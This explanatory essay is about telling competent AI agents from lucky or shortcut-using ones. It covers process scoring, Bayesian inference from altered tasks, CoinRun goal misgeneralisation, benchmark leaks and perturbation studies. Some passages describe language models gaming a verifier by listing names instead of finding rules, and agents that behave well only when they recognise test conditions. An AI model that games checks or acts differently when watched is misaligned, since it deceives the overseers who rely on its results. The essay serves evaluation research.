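### The case against process scoring

A valid method can get a low process score because it is unfamiliar. AgentLens gave low scores to 15 repairs that solved the problem differently from earlier runs. The same thing happens in mathematics, where Agrawal and colleagues found that process scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500, but that many correct solutions to harder problems got low scores. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their filter could remove "diverse but valid solutions" if the grader prefers a particular style. In training, such a preference would gradually make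 a model more conventional, which would do the most harm on hard problems, where an unusual approach may be the only one that works.

Process scores can also reward reasoning that merely reads well, as with the four equal variables. A grader usually sees only the reasons the agent wrote down, and scoring them can't show whether they produced the action, though removal tests can.

Finally, graders make mistakes, including human graders. In the comparison by Uesato and colleagues, the figure of 12.4 per cent for flawed solutions is an average over raters who often disagreed. It falls to 2.1 per cent if a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, and rises to 22.8 per cent if one rater is enough.

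Defenders of process scoring can answer that result tests have the same faults. OpenAI notes that the tests attached to a software change are often too strict, because they were written to check one particular repair rather than every repair that would work. A valid but unfamiliar solution can therefore fail result scoring as well as process scoring. This reply is fair for programming, but much less so for maths problems with a single numerical answer.

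*ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave its grader a full reference solution instead of just the final answer, and found that the grader became better at telling sound reasoning from unsound. But a grader that sees one worked solution may become more likely to reject other valid ones. Before using a task, FrontierCode checks that its grader rejects a deliberately wrong solution and accepts a valid one that differs from the standard solution.

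It also helps to score facts about a run instead of its style. A grader can check the record to see whether the agent opened the current policy before paying a refund, and any competent method has to establish the current limit somehow. Graders may disagree about whether the agent's reasoning was "clear" or "systematic", and a model in training can learn to imitate either quality. The objection about unfamiliar methods is much weaker when the score depends on a short list of checks that could have changed the decision.

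A trainer can sometimes change the tasks instead of grading the reasoning. Problems with several different radii expose the wrong formula for a circle's area. A trainer could also give the refund agent 26-day returns from all five product categories and reward only correct refunds. Relying on the stale file would then fail four times in five, so the agent would have a reason to look for the current policy without a grader having to write a rule for it.

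## Predicting behaviour in new situations

Operators study an agent's past runs mainly to decide what to trust it with next. A competent success is a good guide because the agent will still have the same skill on the next run. A lucky success is a weaker guide because it also depended on a coincidence that may not recur.

An agent that reads the stale file and one that reads the current policy can look identical for a long time. If the shop's first twenty 26-day returns all happen to come from the fifth category, the shop can't tell from the results which source its agent reads.

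### What twenty successes can show

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be competent or to rely on a shortcut, meaning a method that works only because of some regularity in the tasks it usually gets. A competent agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time on every task. An agent with the shortcut succeeds 95 per cent of the time on familiar tasks, but only 30 per cent of the time on altered tasks that lack the regularity. By Bayes' rule,

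odds of competence after a result = odds before × (probability of the result if competent ÷ probability of the result with the shortcut).

Both kinds of agent have about a 36 per cent chance of succeeding on twenty familiar tasks in a row, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. The predicted success rate on altered tasks is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 62.5 per cent, and two hundred more familiar successes would not change it.

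A competent agent would succeed on three altered tasks in a row with a probability of 0.95³, or about 0.857. An agent using the shortcut would do so with a probability of 0.30³, or 0.027. Three successes are therefore about 32 times as likely if the agent is competent, so observing them raises the probability of competence to about 97 per cent and the predicted success rate to about 93 per cent.

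| Results | Probability that the agent is competent | Predicted success on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 familiar successes | 50% | 62.5% |
| The same, plus 1 altered success | 76% | 79% |
| The same, plus 3 altered successes | 97% | 93% |
| The same, plus 2 altered successes and 1 altered failure | 42% | 57% |
| The same, plus 1 altered failure | 7% | 34% |

Testing an agent in a new situation is informative only if the rival explanations predict different results. If an altered task is so hard that both kinds of agent fail it nine times in ten, the tester can't tell from the result which kind they have.

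The familiar successes have some value because they rule out other explanations. An agent that succeeded only half the time would have about a one in a million chance of succeeding twenty times in a row. Real shortcuts may also fail slightly more often than skill does, even on familiar tasks. If the shortcut worked on 90 per cent of familiar tasks instead of 95, twenty familiar successes would raise the probability of competence to about 75 per cent, the same as one success on an altered task.

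### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration of this problem is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which trained agents to play the video game CoinRun. The agents were small neural networks that learned from the screen, not language models. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The software generated levels too varied for an agent to succeed by memorising a few routes. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent earned the same reward whether it went for the coin or ran to the end of the level.

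The researchers then put the coins in random places. The agents generally ignored them and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skill but used it to pursue something other than the coin.

Either running to the right or heading for the wall could explain this behaviour, but further experiments favoured the first explanation. In another game, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training rewards had not determined whether the colour or the shape mattered.

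An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. *CoinRun* (2023) gives figures from a later version of the experiment. A baseline agent collected the coin 55.5 per cent of the time, and an agent with the standard training collected it only 3.63 percentage points more often. Even that advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava and getting stuck less often. Most of the standard agent's successes may therefore have been lucky.

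Random placement is therefore a weaker test than it seems. Suppose an agent that pursued the coin would get it in 95 per cent of these levels. It would then be only about four times as likely as the standard agent to get three coins in a row. A tester would learn more from levels where the coin is far from the route to the end.

More varied training largely solved the problem. Placing the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents coped with coins anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over only its last fifth. Agents in mazes needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the training mazes had cheese across quite a large region. The training score could not have shown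 how much variety was needed.

### Shortcuts in language models

Language models also take shortcuts. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explained the difference, such as "trains with a red car go east". A program checked each answer against the trains in the puzzle, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

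To detect such answers, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works, but a list fails because its names no longer refer to anything. GPT-5 produced 4 of these shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, while the much smaller GPT-5 Nano produced 368. On the hardest 250 puzzles, the original check would have put Nano well ahead, with a pass rate of about 77 per cent to GPT-5's 50. After the renaming, Nano's rate was 3 per cent and GPT-5's was still 50.

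These models date from 2025, and the puzzles cover one narrow kind of reasoning. They also asked for a rule, so a list is a failure that the checker missed rather than a lucky success. But Helff and colleagues showed how such a habit can arise. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, using the original check to reward one and the renamed version to reward the other. About halfway through 500 training steps, the first copy began to earn more and more reward from answers that failed the renamed check, while the second never did.

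Testing an agent on new tasks may not expose a shortcut, as Chen and Chen (2026) found in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household jobs, such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. The benchmark sets aside 134 games in unseen rooms. Chen and Chen solved all 134 with a script that searches places in a fixed order, based on where objects usually were in the training games, and checks only whether the object is there.

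At each step an agent receives a description of what it can see and a list of the actions it may take. "Take bowl 1" is on the list only when the bowl is there, so an agent can find the bowl without using the description. Chen and Chen wrote one script that used the description and another that used the list. To tell the two scripts apart, they added false "take" actions to the list. They also made some actions fail and leave the room unchanged, to see whether an agent checked its work.

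| | Ordinary unseen games | False actions in the list | 30% of manipulations fail silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script using the description | 100% | 100% | 33.6% |
| Script using the list | 100% | 18.7% | Not tested |
| GiGPO-7B, a trained language model | 91.8% | 83.6% | 87.3% |

GiGPO-7B solved 74.6 per cent of the games when every description was blank. It solved only 23.9 per cent when the list of actions also contained false ones, so it had been using both the descriptions and the list. A false hint about an object's location lowered its success rate by 26.9 percentage points.

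Using the list is a sound method for an agent that will always have one, but it would be useless to a household robot, which has to see the bowl. Chen and Chen, who tested only small open models, also point out that the agents had never encountered false actions or silent failures in training, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the losses.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *AgentPerturb*, which opens with an agent that approves a forbidden refund because its policy document is out of date. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. They then altered the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. Each alteration removed information the agent needed, added irrelevant information or introduced an error, but left a way to complete the task.

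Every model scored lower than it had originally. The average score on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, fell from 70.3 to 55.0 per cent. On Toolathlon, which involves long tasks across several applications, it fell from 25.0 to 18.4 per cent. Some of the APEX-Agents results show how little could be learned from the original scores.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
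| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0% | 36.4% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score of all ten models but came seventh on the altered tasks. Part of its original lead may have been chance, because there were only 25 tasks. A model's robustness on one benchmark also did not predict its robustness on the other. Kimi-K3 lost 2.5 per cent of its score on APEX-Agents, the smallest share of any model, but 28.1 per cent on Toolathlon.

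A failure on an altered task doesn't prove that the original success was lucky. Some alterations made the task harder, for example by requiring the agent to ask for missing information, and a competent agent may also fail because of how a test is worded. But Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original, and found that it rarely questioned the altered information and often passed on errors without checking them. The refund agent has the same flaw, which the robustness metrics that Rabanser and colleagues used can miss.

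A convincing explanation doesn't protect against such mistakes either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading passage. The passage reduced correct answers from 62.2 to 49.1 per cent and sound reasoning from 57.9 to 45.9 per cent, but the form of the answers stayed intact.

### Whether a good process predicts later success

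If altered tasks take a lot of work to build, a tester might hope to get the same information by grading how the agent reached its earlier successes. In the closest study of this idea, *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026), Yan, Wang and colleagues asked small models to write a test that would detect a known bug in a program. Each agent could run its test on the faulty program, where it should fail, but could not see the repaired version.

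Of 1,255 runs, 722 produced a test that failed on the faulty program, as it should. Hidden checks then examined whether each of these tests passed once the bug was repaired, gave the same result when repeated, and still failed after an unrelated change to the program. Only 208 of the 722 met all three conditions. Most of the others had failed on the faulty program for a reason other than the bug.

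Language models graded the runs without seeing the hidden results. The largest grader gave some of the 722 runs above-median process scores, and 42.0 per cent of those passed the hidden checks, compared with 17.2 per cent of the rest. The process score therefore provided information about the hidden results that the visible result did not.

A grader's score was less informative once the cost of each run was also considered. A statistical model using only the visible result and the cost ranked a run that passed the hidden checks above one that failed them about 83 per cent of the time. Adding the largest grader's score raised this to about 88 per cent, while four smaller graders made no clear difference. Simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its test, captured most of the improvement. Ninety-one per cent of the tests that passed the hidden checks came from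 two software projects, so the figures may not carry over to other work.

*RigorBench* (2026) compared four harnesses for coding agents over about 410 runs. Harnesses that produced more disciplined work also had better results, but among runs with the same harness, discipline did not reliably predict success. Four harnesses are too few to establish a general relationship.

Both studies concern the quality of the same piece of work. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that agents that succeed by trial and error may behave unpredictably when actions are irreversible, but they did not test this. No published study appears to have graded an agent's successful runs and then measured whether the grades predict the agent's performance on altered tasks. Such a study would have to compare agents with equal success on the original tasks, because otherwise the grades might only reflect which agents were already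 doing better.

Process scores will probably predict behaviour in new situations only some of the time. A grader who checked whether the refund agent opened a policy, read it correctly and applied it would give full marks to the run with the stale file. The score would predict the next failure only if the grader also checked whether the policy was current.

### When the evaluator is right by luck

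An evaluator's belief that an agent is competent can itself be true by luck. Suppose she gives an agent 500 published programming problems, and it solves 80 per cent of them. Unknown to her, the solutions were in its training data, and it could have got the same score by remembering them. The agent is also a good programmer, so her belief is true, and if she had no reason to suspect a leak, it is justified. But she would have believed the same of an agent that remembered the solutions and couldn't program, so her belief is true by luck, like that of the man who reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

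Some luck in testing is harmless. If an evaluator happens to include an order from another category and so discovers the refund agent's mistake, the evaluator has only evidential luck, which is luck in obtaining the evidence.

Leaks are a problem for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks used in several of the studies of agents' consistency and lucky passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description, so they had evidently seen at least some of the material in training.

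Some of the tests were faulty as well. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. One, for example, imported a function called get_annotation, so a repair that worked but gave the function another name would fail. Others checked for repairs to bugs that were not part of the task.

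These flaws make good agents look worse, while leaks make agents look better. The two errors need not cancel out, and they can combine. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter called edit_only, which the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Although success on a hard problem is normally evidence of skill, success on one that is nearly impossible without inside knowledge is better evidence that the model has seen the answer.

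The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed. It represents about 82 tasks, or at least 16 per cent of the 500. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed". The group blocks network access and deletes the later history of each project, which stops a model from looking up the human repair during a run but not from remembering it.

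Memory may also explain some of the quick, untested repairs that AgentLens called lucky. A model that already knows the answer has little need to explore the program or test its work. Nobody can tell from the record of a run alone whether the model already knew the answer.

Before such leaks were known, evaluators could reasonably rely on a high score. An evaluator who still relies on the score alone is like the refund agent that skips the line marking its file as superseded. Evaluators can get better evidence by writing new problems, or by changing old ones so that the remembered solution no longer works.

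An agent's test results may not predict its behaviour in real use if the agent can tell when it is being tested. Test customers may have obviously invented names, for example, or every payment may go to the same dummy account. If the agent behaves well only when it recognises such signs, its test results will match those of an agent that always behaves well. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two agents, so the evaluator needs tests without these signs, or evidence from real use.

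### How far a test result reaches

The calculation with three altered tasks assumed that the agent was either fully competent or used one particular shortcut. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that it uses a second shortcut, which works with these alterations but fails with others, and that the first two possibilities have a probability of 45 per cent each. After three altered successes, the probability of competence is about 80 per cent instead of 97 per cent. The first shortcut is now very unlikely, but the second still has a probability of about 18 per cent, because an agent using it would be as likely to succeed at these three tasks as a competent one.

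A tester can design another test for the second shortcut, but there may be a third. No finite set of trials covers every new situation, and a tester can only find shortcuts that somebody has thought of or that varied testing happens to expose. Three successes in altered trials are strong evidence about how the agent handles that kind of alteration, but much weaker evidence about how it will behave when the shop starts selling abroad.

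Testers therefore need to decide which new situations matter, and that depends only on how the agent will be used. Running to the end of the level works in a game where the coin is always there. An agent that relies on ALFWorld's list of actions is dependable as long as the list stays accurate.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes writing these limits into any claim that an agent is reliable. The claim would state how much the agent may do without approval, where it may operate, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. It would no longer hold if the agent went outside those limits, and a new model, new tools or weaker controls could void or narrow it. For the refund agent, the claim might cover refunds of up to $100 on domestic orders in the five current categories, with a person approving anything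 larger.

The shop should set such limits before it looks at the results. Otherwise it could make almost any lucky agent look reliable by narrowing the claim to the cases the agent got right. For example, a claim limited to the fifth category would be true, and it would be useful if the software sent every other order to a person. Without that control, the other four categories remain nearby cases, because those customers will keep asking for refunds.
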